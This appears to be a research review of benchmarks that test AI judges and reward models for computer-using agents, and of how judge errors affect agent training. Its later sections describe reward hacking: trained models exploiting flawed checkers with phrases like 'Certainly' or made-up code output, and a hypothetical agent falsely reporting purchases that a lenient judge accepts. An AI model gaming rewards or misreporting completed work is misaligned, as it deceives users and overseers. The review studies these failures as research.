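When SeekJudge and CUAJudge use the same untrained 8-billion-parameter model, SeekJudge accepts four out of five failed runs and has lower balanced accuracy than CUAJudge, which reads many images together. Better access to the evidence is not enough to stop a judge from accepting failed runs.

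CUAStepBench is an unfavourable test for SeekJudge because it consists of runs on which an earlier version's verdicts were uncertain. All the SeekJudge results use the same threshold for turning scores into verdicts, and that threshold may not suit the untrained model. On AgentRewardBench, SeekJudge with Qwen3-VL-8B had a balanced accuracy of about 76%, compared with 68% for OS-Themis on the same model. SeekJudge's design may well help, but how much it helps depends on the runs tested and the threshold used.

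### Letting the judge inspect the environment

The Universal Verifier and SeekJudge can only examine what the run recorded. If the agent edited a spreadsheet and no screenshot shows the changed cells, neither can check the edit, but a judge with tools could open the file.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) measured the value of giving judges access to the agent's environment. The benchmark has 155 tasks and 516 runs in three areas: web search, file and database operations, and office applications. For the last two, the team replays the agent's recorded actions to restore the final state of the environment, and the judge can then list files, query the database or inspect the document. For search tasks, the judge can look up the agent's claims on the web.

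The team tested two models with and without tools. These are their F1 scores, averaged over three runs:

| Tasks | Runs | GPT-5-mini, no tools | GPT-5-mini, tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, no tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search | 27 | 60.8% | 65.9% | 63.7% | 72.5% |
| Deep search | 156 | 68.4% | 75.7% | 62.9% | 82.1% |
| Files | 129 | 60.4% | 67.5% | 60.3% | 72.6% |
| Databases | 100 | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.3% | 72.7% |
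| PowerPoint | 42 | 45.1% | 76.3% | 58.4% | 83.1% |
| Word | 24 | 48.4% | 72.2% | 69.8% | 78.6% |
| Excel | 38 | 64.4% | 81.9% | 70.1% | 79.7% |
| Average | 516 | 59.0% | 72.4% | 64.5% | 77.3% |

Tools helped both models on every type of task, by 13 points on average. The average gives each row equal weight, so the 24 Word runs count as much as the 156 deep-search runs. Weighting by the number of runs reduces GPT-5-mini's gain to about 9.5 points and leaves DeepSeek's at about 14.

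The scores are less impressive when compared with a judge that accepts every run, which would get an F1 of 67% on a set split evenly between successes and failures. Shi and colleagues aimed for that split among the file and database runs. GPT-5-mini with tools does no better than this baseline on either type of task, while DeepSeek beats it by about six points. F1 alone doesn't show whether the tools helped the judges catch failures or recognise successes.

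Shi and colleagues also conclude that their judges with tools consistently beat the best models without them. But in their results, GPT-5-mini with tools does not beat Gemini 3 Pro without them, which averages 75.0%. There is stronger evidence for the narrower claim that a given model judges better with tools. They did not test Gemini 3 Pro with tools, so it is unknown how much a stronger judge would gain.

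Some of the labels are also weaker than expert labels. The wide-search labels come from a majority vote of six language models, so judges of those runs are compared with other models. People labelled the deep-search runs and checked script-generated labels for the rest.

DeepSeek's scores rose with more rounds of tool use, especially on Word and PowerPoint tasks, but more reasoning did not reliably help. DeepSeek's thinking mode made almost no difference (77.1% against 77.3%), and GPT-5-mini scored 72.4% at low reasoning effort, 76.0% at medium and 73.8% at high.

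Inspection works only if someone can restore the environment. The team left out office tasks with unstable screens and search tasks whose answers change quickly. Many runs on live websites can't be replayed because the prices, stock or account have changed, so a judge still has to rely on the record.

### Voting

Sun and colleagues found that a majority vote of their top three judges beat the best single judge by only about a point, at several times the cost. Voting would remove most mistakes if they were unrelated, since three independent judges that are each right about 89.6% of the time would give a correct majority verdict on about 97% of runs.

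The judges tend to fail on the same runs. Choosing models from different developers barely reduces this overlap, since the average agreement between two judges (kappa) is 0.73 within a model family and 0.71 across families.

Sun and colleagues also report that at least one judge in the pool gives the correct verdict on 99% of runs, and conclude that the difficulty is knowing which judge to trust. But this is weak evidence of the judges' ability, because a judge that always accepts and one that always rejects would together reach 100%. Based on the published recalls, Qwen3-VL-30B, which accepts nearly everything, and GPT-5.2, which is strict, would together reach at least 95%.

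Another option is to accept a verdict only when all the judges agree. *CUARewardBench* does this with judges that use different models and prompts, and leaves split cases undecided. In October 2025 this method reached 89.8% precision, compared with 82.9% for the most precise single model, GLM-4.5V.

That precision covers only the runs that every voter accepted, and the vote can leave many others undecided. GLM-4.5V accepted 168 of the 272 runs under one of the benchmark's prompts and 129 under the other. A unanimous vote between the two prompts would leave at least 39 runs (14%) undecided, and adding voters could raise that number but not lower it.

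A developer who is filtering training data can discard the split cases and collect more runs, though the remaining data will contain fewer hard cases. A benchmark can't drop split cases without changing what its success rate measures. Requiring a unanimous vote also won't catch a failed run that every voter marks as a success.

### Training a judge

Sun and colleagues used agreement between judges to label training data for OS-Shepherd. Several strong judges assessed each run, and the team kept the roughly 85% of runs on which the judges were nearly unanimous. This produced 96,600 training examples from about 70,000 runs. Each example includes a written justification, usually by Gemini 3.1 Pro. No person labelled the examples, so any mistake that all the judges shared went into the training data as a correct answer.

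Training first taught Qwen3.5 models to reproduce the justifications and verdicts. A second stage used reinforcement learning on about 3,100 runs. Most were false successes that the model misjudged by default but sometimes judged correctly when it answered repeatedly. A correct verdict in the right format earned a reward of 1, and a wrong one earned 0.1.

These are the results from July 2026:

| Judge | Full set: success recall | Full set: failure recall | Full set: balanced accuracy | Hard set: success recall | Hard set: failure recall | Hard set: balanced accuracy |
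|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 98.9% | 59.9% | 79.4% | 97.7% | 14.1% | 55.9% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.6% | 86.0% | 86.3% | 66.3% | 57.6% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, untrained | 92.4% | 74.5% | 83.5% | 83.7% | 36.9% | 60.3% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.0% | 86.2% | 85.6% | 68.6% | 60.1% | 64.3% |

On OSReward-Hard, the 9B model went from catching 28 of the 198 failures to catching 114, but it also accepted only 57 of the 86 successes, down from 84. Most of the change therefore came from the model becoming stricter, and its balanced accuracy rose by only six points. The 35B model started out less lenient and gained less.

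Sun and colleagues likewise say that the reinforcement-learning stage changes which errors the model makes, not how often it errs. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the first stage. On OSWorld, AndroidWorld and WebArena, whose tasks and runs were not in the training data, the trained judges again caught more failures and recognised somewhat fewer successes, with roughly the same balanced accuracy as before.

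After training, OS-Shepherd-9B performs about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge whose justifications it mostly learned from. Its balanced accuracy is 86.3% on the full set and 61.9% on the hard set, compared with 88.2% and 61.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Training seems to have passed on the larger model's ability without going much beyond it, as one would expect when the labels come from judges.

The main benefit of OS-Shepherd-9B is its low cost. Sun and colleagues estimate that a modest reinforcement-learning run with 51,200 verdicts would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B. For a developer who needs that many verdicts, the realistic alternative is often another cheap judge, and most of those accept far more of the hard failures than OS-Shepherd-9B does.

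Wan and colleagues tested OS-Shepherd-9B on CUAStepBench. Its balanced accuracy was about the same as SeekJudge-9B's, but it was stricter, rejecting more of both the failures and the successes.

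## Testing judgments of single steps

A verdict on a whole run does not show which action went wrong. An agent can take thirty sensible actions and fail because of one wrong click, or make several mistakes, repair them and succeed. If training uses only the verdict, every action in a run gets the same credit or blame. Rosset and colleagues' process label doesn't locate the mistake either, because it is one score for the whole run. Some benchmarks therefore label individual steps and test whether judges can tell good steps from bad.

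### What makes a step correct

Comparing the screens before and after an action often shows whether the action had its intended effect. But as Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, it may not be clear until several steps later whether the action was worth doing.

*CUARewardBench* defines a correct step by its effect on the chance of success:

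P(success | state after the action) > P(success | state before the action)

A step is incorrect if it lowers the chance and redundant if it leaves the chance unchanged. The team mostly left out redundant steps because they did much less harm than incorrect ones and annotators found them much harder to identify reliably.

The formula does not specify who would finish the run. If an agent deletes the wrong row of a spreadsheet, a careful person would probably undo the deletion, but a weak agent might never notice it. The deletion therefore lowers the chance of success much more if the weak agent finishes the run than if the person does.

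Researchers who study step-by-step reasoning have a similar disagreement. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) treats correctness as a property of each step but records only the position of the first error, because it can be unclear what counts as a correct step after that. Other methods score a step by the probability of reaching the right final answer from that step, which they estimate by having a model complete the solution many times. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) argues that this produces noisy labels. A step with an arithmetic error may get a high score if the model later corrects the error and reaches the right answer.

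The other main benchmarks for computer-using agents don't use probabilities. In CUAStepBench, Wan and colleagues count a step as wrong only if it harms the final result or if a later step uses its wrong result. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) divided tasks into subgoals and recorded whether each step advanced one. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) introduced WebRewardBench, which treats an expert's action as the right one and tests whether a judge prefers it to four alternatives.

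These definitions can give different answers for the same action. Suppose an agent has to export a spreadsheet as a PDF. It opens the wrong menu, closes it and then finds the right one. Opening the wrong menu would count as follows:

- On CUARewardBench, it is redundant, so it would probably have no label.
- On CUAStepBench, it is correct, because it did no lasting harm.
- On OSWorld-Pro, it made no progress.
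- On WebRewardBench, it would be a wrong choice if the expert went straight to the right menu.

*AgentProcessBench* (2026) covers agents that call software tools. It has a neutral label for exploratory steps that contribute nothing, and a rule for how an error affects the labels of later steps. The judges it tested were biased towards positive labels, a leniency also seen in verdicts on whole runs.

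### Key actions or every action

*CUARewardBench* has labels for 346 actions, 182 good and 164 bad. The annotators looked for good actions that helped a lot but were not obvious, and for bad actions that did serious damage but looked reasonable. They also labelled bad actions in successful runs and good actions in failed ones, so a judge can't do well just by applying its verdict on the whole run to each action.

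The judges used either the OpenCUA prompt, which shows the run only up to the action being judged, or the SE-WSM prompt, which shows the whole run. The GLM-4.5V, Qwen2.5-VL and GUI-OWL results date from October 2025, and Shang and colleagues published the others in October 2026.

| Judge | Run so far: good actions accepted | Run so far: bad actions rejected | Whole run: good actions accepted | Whole run: bad actions rejected |
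|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.3% | 61.6% | 64.8% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-T | 85.2% | 56.1% | 63.2% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 95.1% | 36.6% | 69.8% | 72.0% |
| GLM-4.5V | 89.0% | 44.5% | 66.1% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 83.0% | 34.8% | 85.2% | 33.5% |
| GUI-OWL-7B | 67.0% | 59.1% | 86.8% | 26.2% |

GLM-4.5V's balanced accuracy is about 67% with either prompt, compared with 80% to 82% when it judged whole runs on the same benchmark. Part of the drop is by design, since the bad actions look reasonable.

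*CUARewardBench* describes the OpenCUA prompt as the more lenient one, because a judge that can't see later steps may miss the damage a step causes. Six of the ten models with results for both prompts, including GPT-5, were more lenient with the OpenCUA prompt, while the other four were more lenient when they saw the whole run. For GPT-5, seeing the whole run mainly changed the balance of errors, and balanced accuracy fell from 77.0% to 75.4%. The two prompts also give different instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing later steps.

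Shang and colleagues try to give the judge the right amount of context. Their method divides a run into groups of consecutive actions that serve the same subgoal. It scores each action using the later actions in its group. It then scores each group by its contribution to the task and revises the group scores in light of the whole run. An action's final score is its own score multiplied by its group's, so it is high only if both the action and its subgoal were useful. The method reached 81.3% accuracy, accepting 87.8% of good actions and rejecting 73.9% of bad ones. GPT-5's better result was 77.7%, a difference of about 12 actions, which could be due to chance.

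Unanimous voting gives more reliable step labels but fewer of them. In *CUARewardBench*, 81.7% of the actions approved unanimously were good, and 85.1% of those rejected unanimously were bad. The published rates imply that the vote left about 190 of the 346 actions undecided.

CUAStepBench labels all 5,634 steps in its 278 runs, whose outcomes Wan and colleagues chose to be hard to determine. Only about 500 of the steps are wrong. These are the paper's 2026 results for runs and steps:

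| Judge | Model | Whole-run F1 | Wrong steps caught | Precision on wrong steps | Step F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash | 74.9% | 43.0% | 48.7% | 45.7% |
| SeekJudge | SeekJudge-9B | 74.2% | 33.1% | 44.5% | 38.0% |
| CUAJudge | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 30.6% | 49.5% | 37.9% |
| SeekJudge | Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.3% | 20.4% | 41.4% | 27.3% |
| CUAJudge | Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.7% | 12.6% | 66.7% | 21.2% |
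| OS-Themis | Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.8% | 14.2% | 17.0% | 15.5% |

The best of these judges misses more than half of the wrong steps, and about half of the steps it flags are correct. It flags only about 4% of the correct steps, but correct steps far outnumber wrong ones. Its accuracy is about 91%, the same as a judge that never flags anything would get, which is why Wan and colleagues report F1. Flagging every step would give an F1 of about 16%, slightly more than OS-Themis gets.

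A judge that scores well on whole runs may not score well on steps. SeekJudge with the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B has a higher whole-run F1 than CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini but catches fewer of the wrong steps. Codex with GPT-5.5, which led the judges on whole runs, gave no step labels. The human expert has no step score either, so we don't know how much better a careful person would do.

The step scores may understate some judges' ability. Judges sort each step into nine classes, three of which count as wrong. One of those three is for repeating an action when its result is already known and no later step needs it. By the annotators' definition, a harmless repetition is correct, so a judge can lose precision by using this class as instructed. CUAJudge and OS-Themis also had no step-labelling method of their own, so they used SeekJudge's prompt, which may suit them less well.

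Letting the DeepSeek and Gemini version of SeekJudge ask questions about individual screenshots helped it more with judging steps than with judging whole runs. Its step F1 rose by 7.0 points, from 38.7% to 45.7%, compared with 2.3 points for whole runs.

#### The same judge on two sets of labels

A judge can look much better when a benchmark labels only key steps. For example, ten runs might have 200 steps in total, 20 of them wrong. A judge catches 60% of the wrong steps and wrongly flags 15% of the correct ones. One benchmark labels all 200 steps, while another labels only the 20 wrong steps and 20 key correct ones.

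| | All 200 steps | 40 key actions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps caught | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Correct steps wrongly flagged | 27 of 180 | 3 of 20 |
| Precision on wrong steps | 31% | 80% |
| F1 on wrong steps | 41% | 69% |
| Accuracy | 82.5% | 72.5% |

The judge is equally good in both columns. Its F1 is higher on the key actions because the second benchmark omits 160 correct steps, 24 of which the judge had marked as wrong. Its accuracy is lower there because the judge is better at recognising correct steps than wrong ones, and the full set consists mostly of correct steps.

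The effect can also change which judge scores higher. On the 346 key actions, GPT-5's F1 on bad actions is 72% when it sees the run so far and 76% when it sees the whole run. If it made errors at the same rates on a set with CUAStepBench's mix of steps, its F1 would be about 51% and 31%. The whole-run prompt is stricter, so it catches more bad actions, but it would also flag around 1,800 correct steps.

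These are illustrations, since the rates would probably change too. Ordinary correct steps may be easier to recognise than the non-obvious ones *CUARewardBench* chose, and the benchmark's bad actions may be harder to catch than ordinary mistakes. Choosing deceptive actions lowers a judge's score, but leaving out routine and redundant steps tends to raise its F1.

### Matching steps to subgoals

OSWorld-Pro has 305 desktop tasks with 2,814 subgoals, which usually have to be completed in order. A language model drafted the subgoals and people corrected them. For each of about 16,800 steps, annotators recorded which subgoal the step targeted, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. If the task is to add a closing slide to a presentation, clicking "New Slide" targets the subgoal of creating the slide. The click can make progress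 without completing the subgoal, which requires that the slide now exists where the user wanted it.

Wang and colleagues report more than 5,000 person-hours of work, or about 18 minutes per step. A reviewer labelled each run without seeing the annotator's answers, then gave feedback. The table compares the reviewers with GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge with the highest average, at its maximum reasoning setting. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "yes" answers and the F1 for "no" answers.

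| Question | Kappa between people | Reviewers' macro-F1 | GPT-5.6 Sol's macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal targeted | 0.987 | 98.4% | 97.0% |
| Feasible | 0.847 | 91.6% | 61.9% |
| Progress | 0.869 | 94.1% | 74.7% |
| Complete | 0.940 | 97.6% | 94.3% |

The kappas are far higher than those for whole-run labels in CUAVerifierBench, probably partly because the questions are narrower and the rules are detailed. For example, a step can target only the last subgoal that the previous step targeted or the one after it, so the first question has few plausible answers. If the annotators' labels in this comparison are the ones they revised after feedback, the kappas overstate how well people agree independently.

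OSWorld-Pro counts redundant steps as no progress, so it includes the steps that *CUARewardBench* found hard to label. A kappa of 0.869 suggests that people can identify these steps consistently when given explicit subgoals.

GPT-5.6 Sol scores close to the reviewers on targets and completion but much lower on feasibility and progress. Wang and colleagues suspect that the last two questions are more subjective, but that can explain only a small part of the gap, because the reviewers still scored above 90% on both. The judge called the subgoal infeasible on only 5.1% of steps, compared with 15.3% for the annotators, so it caught at most a third of the infeasible ones. Reasoning made it less likely to call a subgoal infeasible, since the figure was 9.7% with reasoning switched off.

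The progress score probably overstates the judge's ability. It includes only steps on which the judge had already correctly identified the subgoal and whether it was feasible, so an earlier mistake removes the step from the later scores.

All the judges are versions of GPT-5.6, because the test sends every screenshot in a run at once and the other models the team tried could not handle such large requests. Judging the whole set at maximum reasoning cost about $250 with Sol and $15 with Luna, the cheapest version. Luna scored 93.3% on completion, nearly matching Sol, but only 52.8% on progress.

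Wang and colleagues also use GPT-5.6 Sol to score agents, relying on its 94.1% agreement with people about whether each subgoal was completed. But an agent gets credit for a task only if it completes every feasible subgoal. If the judge's errors were independent, it would judge every subgoal correctly in only about 58% of tasks with nine subgoals. The real figure is probably higher because errors are likely to cluster within tasks, but the agreement rate for single subgoals doesn't establish how reliable the agents' scores are.

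### Choosing between candidate actions

In WebRewardBench, a judge scores five possible actions on the same page and does well if it gives the expert's action the highest score. It doesn't have to decide whether any single step is right. This format suits agents that compare several actions before taking one. Kim and colleagues argue that checking actions in advance is especially useful on the web, where an agent may not be able to undo a purchase.

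The main score is mean reciprocal rank (MRR). A judge gets 1 for ranking the expert's action first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, averaged over all steps. A stricter score, trajectory accuracy, counts a run only if the expert's action came first at every step. These are the May 2025 results for text-only judges on the 69 steps from WebArena:

| Judge | Checklist of subgoals | MRR | Trajectory accuracy |
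|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | No | 34.4% | 5% |
| GPT-4o mini | Yes | 60.0% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | No | 59.2% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 69.7% | 15% |
| Web-Shepherd-8B | Yes | 97.8% | 85% |

Random ranking would give an MRR of 45.7%, so GPT-4o mini did worse than chance without a checklist of subgoals. This may be because tied scores count against the judge. Both GPT models did better with the checklist.

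Web-Shepherd, the judge that Kim and colleagues trained, is far ahead, but it has the advantage of training data made up of similar comparisons between expert and rejected actions, with the same kind of checklist. The trajectory accuracies on this set are all multiples of 5%, which suggests it has only 20 runs. Web-Shepherd's 85% would then be 17 of 20, with a 95% interval of 64% to 95%. The benchmark also has 707 steps from Mind2Web, a set of recorded web tasks, on which Web-Shepherd's trajectory accuracy was between 51% and 61%.

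The expert's action may not be the only good one. Kim and colleagues give an example from building their training data, in which one action clicks the search box and another types the product name into it straight away. They use rules to filter out such cases but can't catch them all. *PRO-CUA* (2026) makes the same objection to training rewards that require an agent to match an expert's action, and adds that such rewards apply only to states from successful runs. WebRewardBench shares this limit because its pages come from expert demonstrations, so it can't test whether a judge recognises a good way to recover from a mistake.

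### Why the scores are not comparable

The four benchmarks differ in which steps they include, how many labels are negative and how they calculate the score. The last column gives the score of a judge that ignores the run and always gives the same answer or, on WebRewardBench, ranks the candidates at random.

| Benchmark | Steps | Negative labels | Score | Best result above | Judge that ignores the run |
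|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUARewardBench | 346 key actions | 47% | Accuracy | 81.3% | 53% |
| CUAStepBench | 5,634 executed steps | about 9% | F1 on wrong steps | 45.7% | 16% |
| OSWorld-Pro, progress | about 16,800 executed steps | about 29% of feasible steps | Macro-F1 | 74.7% | about 41% |
| WebRewardBench, WebArena part | 69 steps with five candidates each | 80% of candidates | MRR | 97.8% | 45.7% |

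The best step score in Wan and colleagues' tests is 45.7%, which happens to equal the score for random ranking on WebRewardBench. The meaning of "recall" also differs between benchmarks, because *CUARewardBench* calculates it on good actions and CUAStepBench on wrong ones.

If benchmarks reported the share of wrong steps a judge catches and the share of correct steps it flags, their results would no longer differ because of the metric or the mix of labels. A benchmark that labelled every step and marked the key actions could also report both kinds of score for the same judge. Benchmarks would still differ in what they count as a wrong step. For example, flagging the harmless visit to the wrong menu is an error on CUAStepBench but correct on OSWorld-Pro, where the step counts as making no progress.

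## Whether a benchmark score predicts results in training

Developers who choose a reward model by its benchmark score assume that a more accurate judge will train a better agent. A simple argument supports this assumption when the judge's errors are random, but real judges repeat many of their errors. Only a few experiments have trained agents with judges whose benchmark scores are known.

### Random errors

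Suppose a run earns a reward of 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise. On average, a success then earns *s*, the judge's success recall, and a failure earns 1 − *f*, where *f* is the judge's failure recall. A success therefore earns more than a failure by:

*s* − (1 − *f*) = *s* + *f* − 1

This reward gap is the same quantity as Youden's *J*.

The effect of the gap depends on the training method. All the agent experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the agent attempts the same task several times. GRPO calculates each run's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the run's reward and dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes the behaviour in runs with a positive advantage more likely.

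Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, calculated how random judging errors affect this process. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the runs, the average advantage of a success exceeds that of a failure by:

*J* / √(*q*(1 − *q*))

In their model, the speed of learning at a given success rate is proportional to this difference, *J*. The agent improves if *J* is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. As long as *J* is positive, the judge's errors slow the agent's learning but don't change its final result.

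The table shows the formula's results for four judges, using their recalls on *OSReward* in July 2026. The last two columns give the speed of learning as a percentage of the speed with a perfect judge.

| Judge | Reward gap, full set | Reward gap, OSReward-Hard | Speed when 10% of runs succeed | Speed when 50% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 61% | 80% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 0.73 | 0.24 | 53% | 73% |
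| GPT-4o | 0.66 | 0.08 | 41% | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.46 | 0.00 | 28% | 55% |

A judge's errors do more damage while the agent is weak, because many of the accepted runs are then failures. If an agent's runs all resembled those in OSReward-Hard, it would learn almost nothing from Qwen3-VL-30B's rewards. With runs in groups of eight, the judge would accept every run in nearly 90% of groups, and a group whose runs all earn the same reward has no effect on the agent.

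Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a small model to write Python programs and adding random errors to the reward. As predicted, the model improved when the gap was positive and got worse when it was negative. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that the model scored 20.8 without added errors. With a gap of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances.

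*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry. Rejecting 10% of correct answers at random lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score from 48.4 to 47.8, while accepting 10% of wrong answers lowered it to 46.8. Rad and colleagues' formula may explain part of this difference. For an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, wrongly rejecting 10% of successes slows learning by about 6%, while wrongly accepting 10% of failures slows it by about 31%. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the figures are reversed.

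Even when random errors only slow learning, they often leave a weaker agent at the end, because training budgets are finite. Some models also tolerate fewer errors than the theory predicts. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards on a random share of maths questions. With 40% reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% accuracy, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, even though the reward gap was still 0.4.

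#### Comparing runs of the same task

A benchmark's recalls may also overstate the reward gap that matters in GRPO, which compares runs of the same task. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 90% of runs succeeding, and half are hard, with 10% succeeding. A judge that accepts every run of an easy task and rejects every run of a hard one would have recalls of 90% on both successes and failures. Its reward gap would be 0.80, the same as Claude Opus 4.8's, but the agent would learn nothing from it because all runs of a task would earn the same reward.

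Real judges read the runs, but some of their accuracy may come from recognising hard tasks. *OSReward* can't measure this well because it has only one to three runs per instruction. A benchmark with many runs of each task could report how often a judge ranks a success above a failure on the same task. To deal with this problem, Wan and colleagues left the scores for how feasible and how ambiguous the goal is out of SeekJudge's training reward, since these scores are the same for every run in a group.

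### Errors that an agent can repeat

A judge's random errors largely cancel out over training. Suppose an agent fails all eight attempts at a task. A perfect judge rejects them all, and the agent learns nothing. A judge with Claude Opus 4.8's failure recall would wrongly accept at least one about 61% of the time, and training would reinforce that run as strongly as a single real success. If the errors are random, the accepted runs will have little in common, so training on many groups of attempts won't reinforce any particular mistake much. But if the judge always accepts the same kind of failure, training will make that failure more common.

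Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this difference on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two small models with a correct checker, then repeated the training with checkers that had deliberate faults:

- One checker wrongly rejected correct answers written in a common format. The models learned to avoid the format and ended up about as accurate as with the correct checker.
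- Another accepted answers that were only close to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and the models stopped improving at a lower level.
- A third accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model began its answers with the word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, against 85.6% with the correct checker.
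- A fourth accepted any answer containing "python". The model learned to write something that looked like code and make up the output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. A pattern that rarely caused checker errors at first could still ruin the model, and in one comparison the checker with the higher error rate did less damage. According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage depended on how much extra reward the pattern earned and how often the model already produced it. The models did not exploit a pattern that worked only half the time.

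Trajectory judges seem to have faults that an agent can learn to exploit. They rely heavily on text the agent writes, and their most common error is to accept an incomplete task as complete. Suppose that in 1% of its failed runs, an agent leaves the item in the cart but reports a purchase, and the judge always accepts the report. In a benchmark with 579 failures, like *OSReward*, this would be about six runs, adding about one percentage point to the false positive rate. In training, such a run might be the only one in its group to earn a reward. Training would then make false reports more common, and eventually most of the agent's failures could be ones the judge accepts.

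Gupta and Joshi review cases in which models found such faults in judges on their own, though the judges assessed written answers, not agent runs. Zhao and colleagues trained a model with a judge that tended to accept answers opening with a phrase typical of reasoning, and eventually 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". Li and colleagues trained on maths problems with a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts, and 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

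Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is still informative. Egashira and colleagues cite a finding by Yan and colleagues that more accurate model judges tended to produce better results in maths training. But in Huang and colleagues' experiments, model-based judges were more accurate than rule-based checkers on a fixed dataset, yet produced worse models because training exploited the judges' faults.

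Another weakness of a fixed test set is that its runs come from other agents or from an earlier version of the agent being trained. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that worked without a reference answer, as trajectory judges usually do. As the model writing the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers that the judge rejected fell from 68% to 17%. The judge's score on the weaker model's answers would have been a poor predictor of how well it judged the stronger model's answers, even if neither model had been trained against it.

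### Training agents with three judges

In July 2026, Wan and colleagues published the most direct test on agents. They trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on three groups of OSWorld tasks: Chrome, the presentation program Impress, and the operating system. For each agent and group, they compared rewards from OSWorld's own checkers, CUAJudge, OS-Themis and SeekJudge. They believe theirs is the first experiment to replace the checkers' reward with a judge's and compare the results. Earlier projects had mostly compared judges with each other or with the untrained agent, or added a judge's reward to the checkers'.

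Each training run had 75 steps, and each step used eight tasks with eight attempts at each. Every 15 steps, Wan and colleagues tested the agent on tasks it had not trained on and used the checkers to decide success. The test success rates given below are averages over all five tests, so they reflect how quickly the agent learned as well as its final result. All the success rates are also averaged over the three groups of tasks.

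| Reward | CUAStepBench F1 | CUAStepBench reward gap | UI-TARS: training success | UI-TARS: test success | Qwen3-VL: training success | Qwen3-VL: test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 74.2% | 0.41 | 38.9% | 28.0% | 48.9% | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 68.5% or 66.7% | 0.43 or 0.36 | 37.7% | 24.5% | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 59.8% | 0.29 | 17.6% | 22.5% | 42.8% | 25.6% |
| OSWorld's checkers | – | – | 46.6% | 22.9% | 56.2% | 30.2% |

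Wan and colleagues benchmarked CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini and again with Qwen3-VL-8B, but they don't state which model supplied the reward in training. They also don't state which model OS-Themis used in training, so its benchmark figures, which come from Qwen3-VL-8B, may not describe the judge used there.

#### Judges against checkers

The checkers produced the highest training success for both agents, as expected, since they also measured it. On the test tasks, SeekJudge outperformed the checkers by 5.1 points for UI-TARS and 1.5 points for Qwen3-VL, an average of 3.3. On the operating-system tasks, however, Qwen3-VL did better with the checkers.

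Wan and colleagues repeated three of the training runs to measure the noise. Test success varied with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points, which gives the 3.3-point lead a standard error of 1.15. Three pairs of runs give a very uncertain estimate of noise, so the lead is weaker evidence than the 2.9 standard errors they report would normally be. Allowing for that uncertainty, the 95% interval for the lead runs from about −0.4 to 7.0 points. SeekJudge probably trained the agents at least as well as the checkers did, but the experiment leaves some doubt about whether it trained them better.

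Overfitting may be one reason for the checkers' weaker test results. Each group had only 12 to 24 training tasks, and an agent can learn to satisfy a particular checker without getting better at similar tasks. Test success with the checkers' reward rose steadily throughout the 75 steps, so a longer experiment might have ended differently.

#### Benchmark scores against training results

For UI-TARS, the three judges rank in the same order in training as on CUAStepBench. For Qwen3-VL, SeekJudge is again first, but OS-Themis is half a point ahead of CUAJudge. Averaged over three groups of tasks, the difference between two rewards has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so neither agent's results show which of the lower two judges is better. Three judges can be ranked in six orders, so a full match would occur by chance one time in six. Wan and colleagues also developed one of the judges.

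SeekJudge has no clear lead over CUAJudge on CUAStepBench in the reward gap, the measure that should matter most in theory. If CUAJudge ran on GPT-5-mini in training, its gap on that benchmark was slightly larger than SeekJudge's. Apart from any difference in accuracy, the judges also gave different kinds of reward. CUAJudge and OS-Themis gave a reward of 1 or 0, while SeekJudge gave a continuous score for the run plus twice the average score of the run's steps.

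Wan and colleagues varied this reward for UI-TARS on the Impress tasks:

| Reward | Test success on Impress |
|---|---|
| OSWorld's checkers | 30.4% |
| CUAJudge | 33.5% |
| SeekJudge, accept or reject only | 35.9% |
| SeekJudge, continuous score | 33.6% |
| SeekJudge, continuous score and step scores | 38.8% |

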